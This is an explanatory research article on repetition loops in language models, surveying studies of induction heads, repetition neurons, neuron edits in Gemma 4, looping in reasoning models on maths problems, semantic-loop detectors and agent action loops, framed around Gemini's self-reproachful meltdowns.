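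Switching repetition neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that these neurons cause roughly 30 percent of the problem. The rest is unexplained. Switching the neurons on while the model was writing normal text produced more loops. In one example, Gemma 2B finished its sentence about kitchen sinks and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so disturbing the network in a general way can cause loops too.

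If induction heads and repetition neurons formed a single circuit, we would expect to find them in related layers. In Gemma 2B, the two groups cluster in some of the same layers, but induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18. Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment between the two groups' layers in Pythia 2.8B or Llama 3.2 3B. These differences don't rule out a connection, because a neuron can respond to a head several layers below it.

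Doan and colleagues removed induction heads and repetition neurons from Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the model on a classification task in which it was given ten examples and had to recognise strings with a pattern, such as XHXH. Removing one induction head made little difference, but removing three or more cut recognition of patterned letter strings by 75 to 77 percent. Removing repetition neurons from the last layers cut it by up to 60 percent. Doan and colleagues hypothesise that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the repetition. The March 2026 survey reports this as a finding, but the experiments show only that both groups contribute. Neurons in the middle layers were the most useful target for reducing loops, because switching them off made output less repetitive with only a small loss in pattern recognition.

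A third approach uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, ideally one for each recognisable pattern. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), activating features associated with repetition made models repeat themselves more, and deactivating those features made them repeat themselves less. Activation had a larger effect in GPT-2 small than in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Deactivation helped most on questions that already produced a lot of repetition.

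### Editing the loops out of Gemma 4

The most direct test on a recent Google model used no emotional text. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the episodes of *The Wire* or the 151 original Pokémon. On the worst combination of model and prompt, seven of eight attempts ended in a loop. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Other attempts got stuck repeating a single short phrase.

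Lazaridis and colleagues recorded one looping answer per model and switched off the attention or feed-forward part of each layer in turn to see how this changed the probability of the loop's next token. In three of the models, they then ranked individual neurons by their estimated effect on that probability. The fourth, Gemma 4 26B, sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts, so they ranked those instead. They then changed the weights of the highest-ranked neurons or experts in each model and generated complete answers again.

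They chose the edits on one set of prompts and tested them on another, with 96 answers per model before the edit and 96 after. They also made five random edits of the same size in the same layers of each model. In some tests, the model could write a private draft ("thinking") before answering.

| Gemma 4 model | Parts edited | Loops before | Loops after | Fewer loops than after every random edit? |
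|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | Only without thinking |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | Only with thinking |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | No |

In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. The E4B result is the most convincing, because editing three of 430,080 neurons made a large difference and none of the random edits matched it. The 31B model without thinking had no loops to remove. The single neuron in the paper's title belongs to E2B. Reversing its effect eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit, but on the test prompts it only reduced loops from six to four, removing five and causing three new ones.

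The test prompts were also close to the originals. All 46 loops occurred on reworded versions of four earlier prompts, and the two new lists, of US states and chemical elements, produced none. Removing a loop does not guarantee a good answer either. With thinking on, the edited E2B finished its reply in 33 of 48 attempts, down from 44 before the edit. In the two largest models, longer output limits mostly turned the remaining failures into "doom looping", an endless cycle of self-correction.

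The study found little evidence that all loops share one circuit. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the ranking on six looping answers each from E4B and 31B, the most important layer never matched the one they had originally edited. Even when two loops came from the same prompt, their lists of the 100 most important neurons overlapped on average by only about 10 percent in E4B and 20 percent in 31B. In 31B, removing only the neurons that ranked highly for both *The Wire* and *Firefly*, another television series, left at least 9 of the original 13 loops, while removing a separate set for each prompt left none. A similar edit to different neurons in Qwen3.5 4B reduced loops from 74 to 42 on 400 new prompts.

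Dhoot and Shah could not provoke frustration in the Gemma 4 family. Its models can fall into ordinary loops quite easily but apparently resist self-reproach, which suggests that a tendency to loop is not enough to produce a meltdown spiral. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What a test on a meltdown would need

These component studies used random tokens, web text, requested repetition and factual lists, and none set out to examine a self-reproachful loop. Outsiders can't test which components produce such a loop in Gemini, because Google doesn't release its weights and the published transcripts don't record the model's internal activity. Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4, is a better candidate because its weights can be downloaded.

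Researchers would first need a spiral they can reproduce exactly, with the full context and sampling settings. Even neutral loops can be hard to reproduce. Two of the eight that Lazaridis and colleagues selected from the 31B model disappeared when they ran the model in different software. Researchers would then identify induction heads and repetition neurons from neutral loops in the same model. Choosing them from the meltdown itself would be circular, since some neurons are bound to be more active there than elsewhere.

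Researchers would then have to measure the activity of these parts separately in the ordinary work before the spiral, in the self-reproach that keeps changing its wording, and in the verbatim repeats. High activity during the repeats alone would prove little, because induction heads also respond when a model copies on request. The decisive test is to switch the parts off, generate many complete replies, and compare the results with those of random edits of the same size. The parts should be switched off in more than one way, because the choice of method can affect the result. A LessWrong post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this...*, describes a case where setting a head's output to zero and setting it to its average value led to different conclusions about which head was responsible.

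If the edit stopped both the identical sentences and the self-reproach before them, it would strongly support the repetition explanation. If the model stopped repeating "I am a disgrace" but kept producing new insults about itself, the copying parts would explain only the end of the spiral. Editing parts identified from neutral loops might also have no effect on the meltdown, since the important neurons overlapped little even between two lists of television episodes. That would not show that the meltdown had an emotional cause, because the same edit might also fail on another neutral loop.

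## Why does a model start to repeat itself when it is stuck?

Self-reinforcement explains why a model is more likely to write a tenth copy of a sentence than a second, but not why it writes the second copy when it could do something more useful. Gemini's meltdowns mostly happened while it was failing at a coding task. If neutral loops also tend to start when a model can't solve a problem, ordinary degeneration could explain how a meltdown begins as well as how it continues.

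### Looping on maths problems

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Reasoning models write a long draft before they answer. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per answer.

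An answer counted as looping if it contained the same 30-gram, a sequence of 30 consecutive words or word pieces, at least 20 times. Gemini's 86 identical sentences would qualify because they contain about 80 overlapping copies of such a sequence, but its changing insults in the file-merging session would not. Pipis and colleagues also tried a looser rule of ten repeats of a 10-gram, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were false alarms, such as a formula the solution had good reason to reuse.

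| Model | Answers that looped at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Models looped less at higher temperatures, and larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. The most informative results are from the OpenThinker3 models, which were trained by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns from text written by a larger one (the teacher). A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher. The smaller student looped in 30 percent of answers and the teacher in 4 percent, so most of the student's looping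 must come from what it failed to learn.

Difficulty also affected looping. Pipis and colleagues picked the 20 easiest and 20 hardest problems for each model, based on its accuracy at temperature 0.8. At temperature 0, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51 percent of its answers to the hard problems and 13 percent of those to the easy ones. Neutral loops also become more common when a model is failing, which weakens the argument that Gemini's breakdown after repeated failure was a sign of distress.

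The two Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then kept writing lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a similar response from Qwen3.5, which settled on a simple request for clarification, labelled it as final, and then kept returning to the same ending. These cases would fit with the rest if a loop starts when the model cannot find a useful next step, either because the step is too hard or because the work is finished.

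In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found frequent looping. They gave two sets of competition problems to open models, including Qwen3.5 and gpt-oss-20b. With greedy decoding, between 50 and 61 percent of the reasoning drafts ended in a loop.

### Why the easy step wins

Pipis and colleagues trace these loops to two mechanisms. They call the first risk aversion, which refers to a pattern in the model's probabilities, not to a fear of being wrong.

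Suppose that at some point in a solution, the training text continues with the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact 30 percent of the time. Restating is easy to learn because the fact is already in the context, but the correct next step is hard to learn because it differs from problem to problem, and the model can't identify which of five possible steps fits the current one.

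Write *p* for the share of the training text that takes the easy step and *n* for the number of hard steps that the model confuses. Since the model can't tell the problems apart, it has to use the same probabilities for all of them. Let *q* be the probability it gives to the easy step. Each hard step is correct equally often, so the best it can do with the remaining probability is to divide it equally, which gives (1 − q)/n to each. Training minimises the average of

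loss = −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/n)

The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to *q* is zero:

p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q)

This gives q = p. The easy step keeps its full probability p, while each of the n hard steps gets only (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each hard step has a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than half that of the easy step. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy step, even though the training text made progress 70 percent of the time. If the easy step leads back to the same choice, as restating a fact does, greedy decoding takes it again.

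The easy step is the most likely whenever *n* is larger than (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.3, three confusable steps are enough. If the easy step appeared only 10 percent of the time in the training text, there would need to be ten.

This calculation treats a step as a single choice, but a model picks one token at a time. Pipis and colleagues argue that the result extends to steps of many tokens, because the probability of a step is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But greedy decoding never compares whole steps. If all five hard steps began with "Let me try", their shared first token would have a probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding would start on one of them. The easy step has its full advantage only if the hard steps already differ from one another at the token where the model chooses between them and the easy step.

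### The mechanism in a small network

Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle to test whether a trained transformer behaves like the formula. Each step in the puzzle is one token. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a scrambled list of connections and must write a route from start to goal. It was trained on routes that, at each point, moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice at the junction is hard, because every later point has a single way forward. Bachmann and Nagarajan had shown in 2024 that transformers fail to learn this choice from ordinary next-token training.

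With greedy decoding, an 85-million-parameter model kept moving back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.48 percent of puzzles, while choosing a branch at random would have reached it in 20 percent. With shorter branches, the same kind of model learned to choose correctly and the loops disappeared.

The jumps back from the junction reappeared when the network was made smaller. On a version of the puzzle with short branches, a 12-layer network never jumped back under greedy decoding, while a 2-layer network did so about 10 times per route and a 1-layer network about 53 times. The smaller networks also gave the jump back more than its 30 percent share, which the formula doesn't predict. Pipis and colleagues retrained all the puzzle models after a reader found a software bug in the first version of the study, which changed some details but not the main conclusions.

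Real reasoning is much messier, so the evidence that the same thing happens there is weaker. On one AIME problem, the 1.5B OpenThinker3 model had to arrange twelve letters into six two-letter words. It kept restating that each word has its letters in alphabetical order, first in varying sentences and then in identical ones. Pipis and colleagues cut the draft off where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher each continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found at least one of the insights needed for the solution in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in only one of the student's. Both models started from the same text, so the difference came from how likely each was to find the next step.

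### Making the same mistake again

A model can also loop while it is still working through a problem, if it keeps making the same mistake. On another AIME problem, the same student made an error in a divisibility argument, reached a contradiction, and started again. It then repeated the error and the contradiction about five more times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this second mechanism, temporally correlated errors, in a version of the puzzle where nothing is hard to learn. Each training route followed a random branch to its end and returned to the junction to try again if the goal wasn't there. A perfect learner would give each of the five branches a probability of 20 percent. The trained model came close, but its small errors made the same branches slightly more likely each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most frequent branch almost 12 times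 on average and reached the goal in only 44 percent of puzzles.

Pipis and colleagues tested whether the model was copying its own earlier choice by looking at the second most likely option, which greedy decoding never selects. That option stayed the same in 60 percent of consecutive visits, so the bias did not depend on what the model had already written.

Training the model on routes that slightly favoured unvisited branches eliminated these loops under greedy decoding. A similar remedy worked in practice. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes an AI system that spent hours proposing new approaches to a problem, but each one ran into an earlier obstacle in different notation. The cycle reliably ended when the system was required to record what it had ruled out and to state what would prove each new proposal wrong.

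Once a student has gone wrong for long enough, a stronger model that continues its text can get stuck too. The OpenThinker3 model eventually got past its contradiction, then got stuck listing sums of three digits. The teacher found the mistake in all five greedy continuations when it took over at the contradiction, but got stuck in all five when it took over at the later loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the confused text before the loop may have contributed. Gemini's long history of failed repairs may have made recovery harder in the same way.

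### What one looping example in a thousand does

Neither mechanism requires the model to become more likely to repeat itself as a loop continues. In the first puzzle, the probability of jumping back stayed near 0.3 however many times the model had already jumped back. Pipis and colleagues then replaced 0.1 percent of the training examples with routes that only cycled between the start and the junction. These were too few to change the model's behaviour early in a route, but once it had jumped back several times, the probability of doing so again rose towards 100 percent in most routes.

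In the version of the puzzle described above, at temperature 0.2, the looping examples raised the average number of jumps back from 6 to 34 and cut the share of puzzles solved from 20 to 10 percent. Pipis and colleagues call this effect a catalyst because it strengthens a loop that something else has started. This result supports the view that self-reinforcement comes from patterns in the training data, and suggests that a few examples might be enough. The second mechanism needed more looping examples (1 percent), and its effect was weaker because random sampling often broke the loop before it could build up.

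### Why a higher temperature is only a stopgap

Raising the temperature makes the easy step less dominant, but it doesn't help the model identify which hard step is correct. The table shows this with numbers from the temperature formula, starting from probabilities of 0.3 for the easy step and 0.14 for each of five hard ones.

| Temperature | Easy step | Correct hard step | Average number of easy steps before a hard one |
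|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90.0% | 2.0% | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 47.9% | 10.4% | 0.9 |
| 1 | 30.0% | 14.0% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 22.6% | 15.5% | 0.3 |

The loop is mostly gone by temperature 1. But raising the temperature without limit would only make all six options equally likely, so the model would never take the correct step more than one time in six, whereas a perfect learner would take it 70 percent of the time.

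The same thing happened in a variant of the puzzle where the training routes sometimes tried a wrong branch. At temperature 1, the trained model's routes averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model solved 72 percent of puzzles within the token limit, while the perfect learner solved nearly all. Where the model's errors were small and merely correlated, temperature almost completely fixed the problem, with average lengths of 29.6 and 29.9. Among real reasoning models, the OpenThinker3 students largely stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

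Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Random sampling reduces loops, but many remain. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed attempts at AIME 2025 and counted a loop whenever a model returned to a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong. Switching from greedy decoding to top-p sampling lowered the share of failed attempts with loops from 83 to 48 percent for the 1.5B distilled Qwen model and from 52 to 38 percent for the 7B version.

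Very high temperatures create a different problem. Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens by disabling the end token. At temperature 2, top-p sampling avoided loops only by producing incoherent text. Top-nσ sampling, which allows only tokens with scores close to the highest, kept the text readable at that temperature, but 71 percent of the outputs still ended in a loop.

### Repetition as a fallback

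The idea that models repeat themselves when they run out of things to say is older than the work on reasoning models. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) proposed that models fall back on both repetition and hallucination (inventing plausible but false facts) when they lack the knowledge they need. They gave models 95 trivia questions that asked for more answers than existed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. They classified each answer as correct, invented or repeated.

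Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger ones invented more answers. Within a single response, the 12-billion-parameter model almost always began with correct answers, moved on to invented ones, and finally repeated itself. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but led to more invented answers and fewer correct ones.

Ivgi and colleagues also describe a stage before exact repetition, in which a sentence keeps its pattern while a name or detail changes. In the July log, Gemini's list of everything it had disgraced looks like this stage, and it comes just before the identical sentences. Repetition may therefore explain the form of the list too, but it doesn't explain why the list was about disgrace.

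Later evidence on the fallback idea is mixed. In the natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon studied, confidence was high from the first round, whereas we might expect it to be low when a loop starts if uncertainty causes repetition. Ivgi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and suggested that uncertainty may disappear from the output probabilities once the model has settled on a fallback. Risk aversion gives a more specific explanation, in which a model could be unsure which step to take and still be confident about every word of the easy step once it has begun. Mahaut and Franzon averaged confidence over each round of the loop, usually about 25 tokens, so one uncertain token at the start of a round would barely lower the average.

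Increasing model size reduced repetition less in their study than the fallback idea suggests. The smallest Pythia model fell into repetition on 98.9 percent of human-written openings. The 6.9B model did so on 83.1 percent, which was no better than the 1.4B model. They ran the largest model with reduced numerical precision and on fewer examples, which makes that comparison less certain.

The forced outputs from Roush and colleagues are a more direct test of what happens when a model has to continue after it would have stopped. With top-p sampling at temperature 1, 95 percent of these outputs ended in a loop. Roush and colleagues then let nine of the models stop when they produced an end token and asked them to continue each time. The rate dropped to 50 percent with the same total length limit. Being able to finish a reply evidently prevents or at least postpones many loops, and a new request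 to continue may also help by changing the context.

A model can also stay stuck after it has identified what to do instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* quotes a response from NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B to an apparently garbled input. The model wrote that it should ask the user for clarification, then went on analysing the input for another 19,498 tokens until it reached the limit.

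### Could an apology be the easy step?

A coding agent whose test has just failed faces a choice much like the one in the formula. The right repair depends on the bug, and several repairs may look equally plausible. An apology fits any failure and requires no understanding of the bug, but it leaves the code unchanged, so the agent faces the same problem again. On this account, self-reproach would play the same role for a stuck agent as restating the alphabetical rule did for the model with the word puzzle. This is an inference from the maths and puzzle experiments, since Pipis and colleagues did not study apologies or agents that edit code.

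The inference fits the end of the July session better than the middle, when the model was still making repairs as it reproached itself. It also fits the file-merging session, where Gemini gave up on the task.

Another difficulty is that at temperature 1, the formula gives the easy step exactly the share it had in the training text. If Gemini was running at that setting, risk aversion would not have made any single apology more likely than it was in the training text. Apologies could still accumulate, because a model that can't find the repair faces the choice many more times. At the invented rate of 30 percent, 25 failures would leave seven or eight apologies in the context, and self-reinforcement could then make further ones more likely.

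The formula also doesn't predict which easy step a model will take. "Let me run the test again" is as easy to write as "I am a disgrace" and changes just as little. Which one the model writes depends on how often similar text followed failure in its training data. That could explain why self-reproach seems to be more common in Google's models than in others. The emotional wording would then be only partly incidental, because any easy sentence could have started the loop, but something about these models made a self-reproachful one unusually easy.

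Researchers could test this by giving Gemma 3 programs that each have one bug and an error message compatible with two, five or ten plausible repairs. They would keep the number of earlier failures and the wording of the conversation the same. After the next failed test, they would generate many continuations and compare how often the model apologises with how often it tries each repair.

If risk aversion explains the apologies, the model should become more likely to apologize than to try any particular repair as the number of plausible repairs grows. A hint that reveals the correct repair should make that repair more likely than an apology, even if all the earlier self-reproach is still in the context. If the rate of apology instead depended on the number of past failures or the user's tone, and the hint made no difference, a distress-like state or imitation of frustrated programmers would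 be a better explanation.

A second experiment could give the agent another easy option, such as a command that reports the task as blocked and ends the session. This should be a real action rather than an instruction, since *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that telling small agents not to repeat a failed call did not reduce repetition. A third experiment could prevent the model from writing apologies. If the model then got stuck repeating "Let me check the file again", the self-reproach would have been one of several easy steps. If it went back to debugging, the self-reproach would have been part of what kept it from the task.

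## Can a model loop without repeating its words?

Self-reinforcement and copying heads help explain why a model repeats the same tokens, as in Gemini's 86 identical sentences. But most of Gemini's self-reproach before that point changed its wording from one comment to the next. A semantic loop repeats the same content or reasoning step in different words. Reasoning models also do this on problems with no emotional content, when they keep returning to the same doubt.

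### What counts as a semantic loop

Some loops that aren't semantic still vary slightly with each repetition. In the Gemma 4 list that got stuck on "Volans", the line numbers kept rising but the answer stayed the same. The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues built finds such collapsed lists by stripping the numbers and looking for at least four identical lines in a row. This method can't find semantic loops because they don't repeat a fixed text.

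Legitimate rechecking is harder to tell apart from a loop, because a careful solver also goes back over earlier steps. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effective reflection, a limited number of corrections that help the model reach an answer, from excessive reflection, where the model keeps revisiting similar issues after it has stopped making useful progress. Excessive reflection is close to a semantic loop. A single sentence rarely shows which kind of reflection it belongs to, because that depends on whether another pass adds anything.

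Models often recheck their reasoning without adding anything. *ReFlect* (2026) describes a setup that prompted models to review their reasoning at fixed intervals. More than 90 percent of the reviews were stock statements that everything was on track, and reviewing changed the answer in one of 60 Qwen runs and none of 60 Llama runs. *What Makes Reasoning Invalid* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern, "echo reflection", in which models working on tasks that needed specialist knowledge restated earlier steps without adding information. A review that adds nothing becomes part of a semantic loop only if the model keeps returning to it.

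### Why counting words misses it

Suppose a model has just written "I have failed at this task again." The table shows three possible next sentences and how much of each already appears in that one.

| Next sentence | Two-word sequences already used | Four-word sequences already used |
|---|---|---|
| I have failed at this task again. | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| I have failed at this job again. | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
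| Once more this task has beaten me. | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The last sentence makes the same point as the original but shares only "this task" with it. Exact repeats of longer sequences are even easier to avoid. If a model kept repeating a 30-word sentence but put in one new word each time, every run of 30 words would contain a new word, and the 30-gram rule that Pipis and colleagues used would never detect a repeat.

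*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) uses another exact-match rule, which searches a reasoning draft for the nearest earlier occurrence of its last 64 characters. The rule can find repeating units of very different lengths, but it fails if those 64 characters differ from every earlier round by even one letter. Such rules are strict to avoid flagging harmless repetition, so loop rates based on them understate how often models get stuck.

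### From reworded doubt to identical sentences

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined whether semantic repetition comes before verbatim repetition. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that includes long division to hundreds of digits and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and told models to write out every step. They counted two kinds of verbatim loop, numerical loops, in which a repeating block of digits filled more than 500 tokens, and statement loops, in which the same sentence or group of sentences kept recurring.

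The 7B distilled Qwen model produced a statement loop in 45 percent of its answers at temperature 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty. The rate was below 3 percent in all five instruction-tuned models without reasoning training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its default settings, produced statement loops in two of 700 answers with thinking on and in none with it off.

Its numerical loops were more common, at 5 and 7 percent, but that measure is doubtful. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, which would count as a loop for any model that writes each digit as a separate token.

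To look for semantic repetition, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's last-layer vectors over each sentence, grouped the sentences into 200 clusters of similar vectors, and tracked the order in which each answer moved through the clusters. In a 14B distilled Qwen model and in Qwen3 8B, answers began cycling through the same clusters before the first exact repeat, while the sentences still differed in wording.

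Those sentences mostly expressed doubt. One cluster from Qwen3 8B included "I'm stuck" and a remark that the model must have made a mistake in its initial assumptions. Duan and colleagues also noticed that statement loops often followed lines such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try". In these puzzles, as in Gemini's July log, varied statements of failure came before the repetition of identical sentences.

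The evidence for this order is plots of individual answers rather than a count across many. The clusters also don't match meanings neatly. One contained both "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", which are more alike in tone than in content. Some of the cycling may therefore be the model returning to a type of sentence rather than to the same thought.

Other cases follow the same order. In the word puzzle, the model restated a rule in varying sentences and then in identical ones. *CodeCrash* (2025) describes a longer collapse in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which had to work out a program's output despite a misleading hint. In four of 479 tasks, it wrote more than 32,000 tokens. It first found the correct output, then kept questioning its logic and redoing the steps. Later it tried cases by brute force and invented explanations. It finally wrote "Hmm" more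 than 12,000 times, so the end alone would look like a simple verbatim loop.

### Doom looping in Gemma 4

If exact repetition is only the last stage of a longer failure, removing it may leave the earlier stages in place. The edited Gemma 4 models provide a way to test this. Lazaridis and colleagues gave the two largest models the three hardest list prompts. They turned thinking on, used no repetition penalty, and set a limit of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. Each row of the table covers 48 answers.

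| Model | Verbatim loop | Collapsed list | Endless self-correction | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 6 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |

Across both models, the edits cut verbatim loops from 41 to 16, but endless self-correction, or doom looping, rose from 23 to 55 and fewer answers finished. In one case, the 31B model wrote thousands of tokens about the title of a single episode of *The Wire*, including "S1E6: The Detail...no...I am looping." Some answers eventually began repeating the same text exactly, while others kept rephrasing lines such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over" until they reached the limit.

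Lazaridis and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest that the models could not recall the fact they needed, and no edit to reduce repetition could supply it. The two smaller models finished at least 46 of 48 answers in every long test, although a finished list can still be wrong.

Doom looping also seems to use some of the same parts of the network as useful checking. At the shorter limit, the original 31B model completed the list of constellations in five of eight attempts, after confirming in its draft that no names began with W, X, Y or Z. The edited model made this final check in only one attempt and went on to doom loop in the others. In the 26B model, switching off the experts most active during long self-correction removed late verbatim loops but caused new loops in five of eight attempts at the Pokémon list, where the original model had not looped.

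### How to detect a semantic loop

An embedding model can catch reworded repetition. It turns each passage into a vector, and passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Word Salad Chopper*, split reasoning drafts at blank lines and flagged any segment whose similarity to an earlier one was at least 0.99. On a set of difficult science questions, the rule flagged 73 percent of the 7B distilled Qwen model's segments under greedy decoding and 25 percent at temperature 0.6.

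A cosine of 0.99 is an angle of only about 8 degrees, so this rule mostly finds near-copies. It would almost certainly miss "Once more this task has beaten me." A lower threshold would catch more rewording, but it would also flag progress. For example, a solver may need both "x = 3 leads to a contradiction" and "x = 4 leads to a contradiction", which look very similar. Comparing every segment with all earlier ones also becomes slow in a long draft.

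A hidden-state monitor avoids these comparisons by using the model's internal vectors. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the vector at each blank line. For the 7B model, its accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, depending on the questions and the temperature. They labelled the training data with the 0.99 rule, counting everything after the start of a loop as looping. These figures therefore don't show how well the classifier would recognise loops in freely reworded text.

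Duan and colleagues used a similar classifier to predict statement loops before the first exact repeat. It gives each sentence *i* a score *x_i*, and the monitor keeps a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

Here *r* is the average score in normal answers. The alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row. Suppose *r* is 1, the threshold is 2 and the total has to stay above it for three sentences. Scores of 0.5, 3, 0.5, 2, 2 and 2 give totals of 0, 2, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The isolated 3 does not set off the alarm, which goes off at the last sentence, the third in a row with a total above 2.

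Across eight models, the monitor warned of 64 to 76 percent of loops, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead, and raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal answers. The false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use, where loops are much rarer than in these balanced tests. If 5 percent of answers looped, a monitor with 76 percent detection and 28 percent false alarms would give 38 correct warnings and 266 false ones in 1,000 answers. The labels recorded only exact repetition, so some of the false alarms may have been semantic loops that never became verbatim. Once a verbatim loop had begun, similar classifiers distinguished it from normal text with at least 99 percent accuracy.

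Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise excessive reflection as a separate state, using the model's attention patterns and the length of the output so far. It scored 89.8 percent on average across five models. But this score combines excessive reflection with three other states, including direct answers and verbatim loops, which may be easier to recognise. Output length alone may also account for part of the score.

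A second language model can also judge the text. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses GLM-4.7 to find the earliest wrong assumption that seriously restricts the later reasoning, and to record whether the model being judged ever corrects it. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a judge to decide whether a reflection merely confirms what came before.

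In the Gemma 4 study, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 81 outputs as repetitive or not and matched the final human verdict on 75. The human reviewers had initially agreed with each other on only 69. The study's rule-based detector found 36 of the 44 repetitive outputs and missed eight that contained long or varying blocks. It also flagged five outputs incorrectly, four of them because it classified lines of legitimate checking as a collapsed list. All 81 outputs came from factual list prompts, so a judge might be more or less accurate on varied self-reproach.

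### Self-reproach in changing words

Gemini's file-merging session looks like a short semantic loop, since its insults vary in wording but all express the same judgment. In the July session, the list of everything Gemini had disgraced was closer to exact repetition, but only the 86 sentences at the end were a verbatim loop. During the earlier attempts, Gemini kept reproaching itself while it was still trying repairs, so its comments may have been looping even when its work was not.

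Changing wording is not by itself a sign of distress, since Gemma 4 reworded its doubts about an episode title for thousands of tokens without any self-loathing. But when the wording changes, a purely token-level account explains only part of a meltdown. Xu and colleagues, and later Chen and Wang, measured how exact copies of a sentence raise the probability of another exact copy. Their results don't show how much one insult raises the probability of a different one.

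Researchers could measure this by putting 20 differently worded statements of failure into a model's context and recording how much they raise the probability of a twenty-first. They could then repeat the test with 20 rewordings of a neutral statement. If both sets raised the probability by a similar amount, self-reinforcement could help explain the reworded self-reproach as well as the identical sentences. If neither set had much effect, Gemini's varied insults against itself would need another explanation.

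## Do agents get stuck in loops that contain no emotion?

An agent can get stuck repeating actions as well as text. In an action loop, it makes the same tool call or cycle of calls again and again without progress. A tool call is a command that the model writes for other software to carry out, such as one to edit a file, run a test or click on a point on the screen. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the call, adds the result to the context and prompts the model for its next step. Gemini was working through a harness in its July session, so action loops are a closer comparison for that meltdown than loops in a list or a maths answer.

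### What agents repeat

The simplest action loop is a single action repeated. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop by mouse and keyboard, that kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty. In *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It ran the search three times without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates each time.

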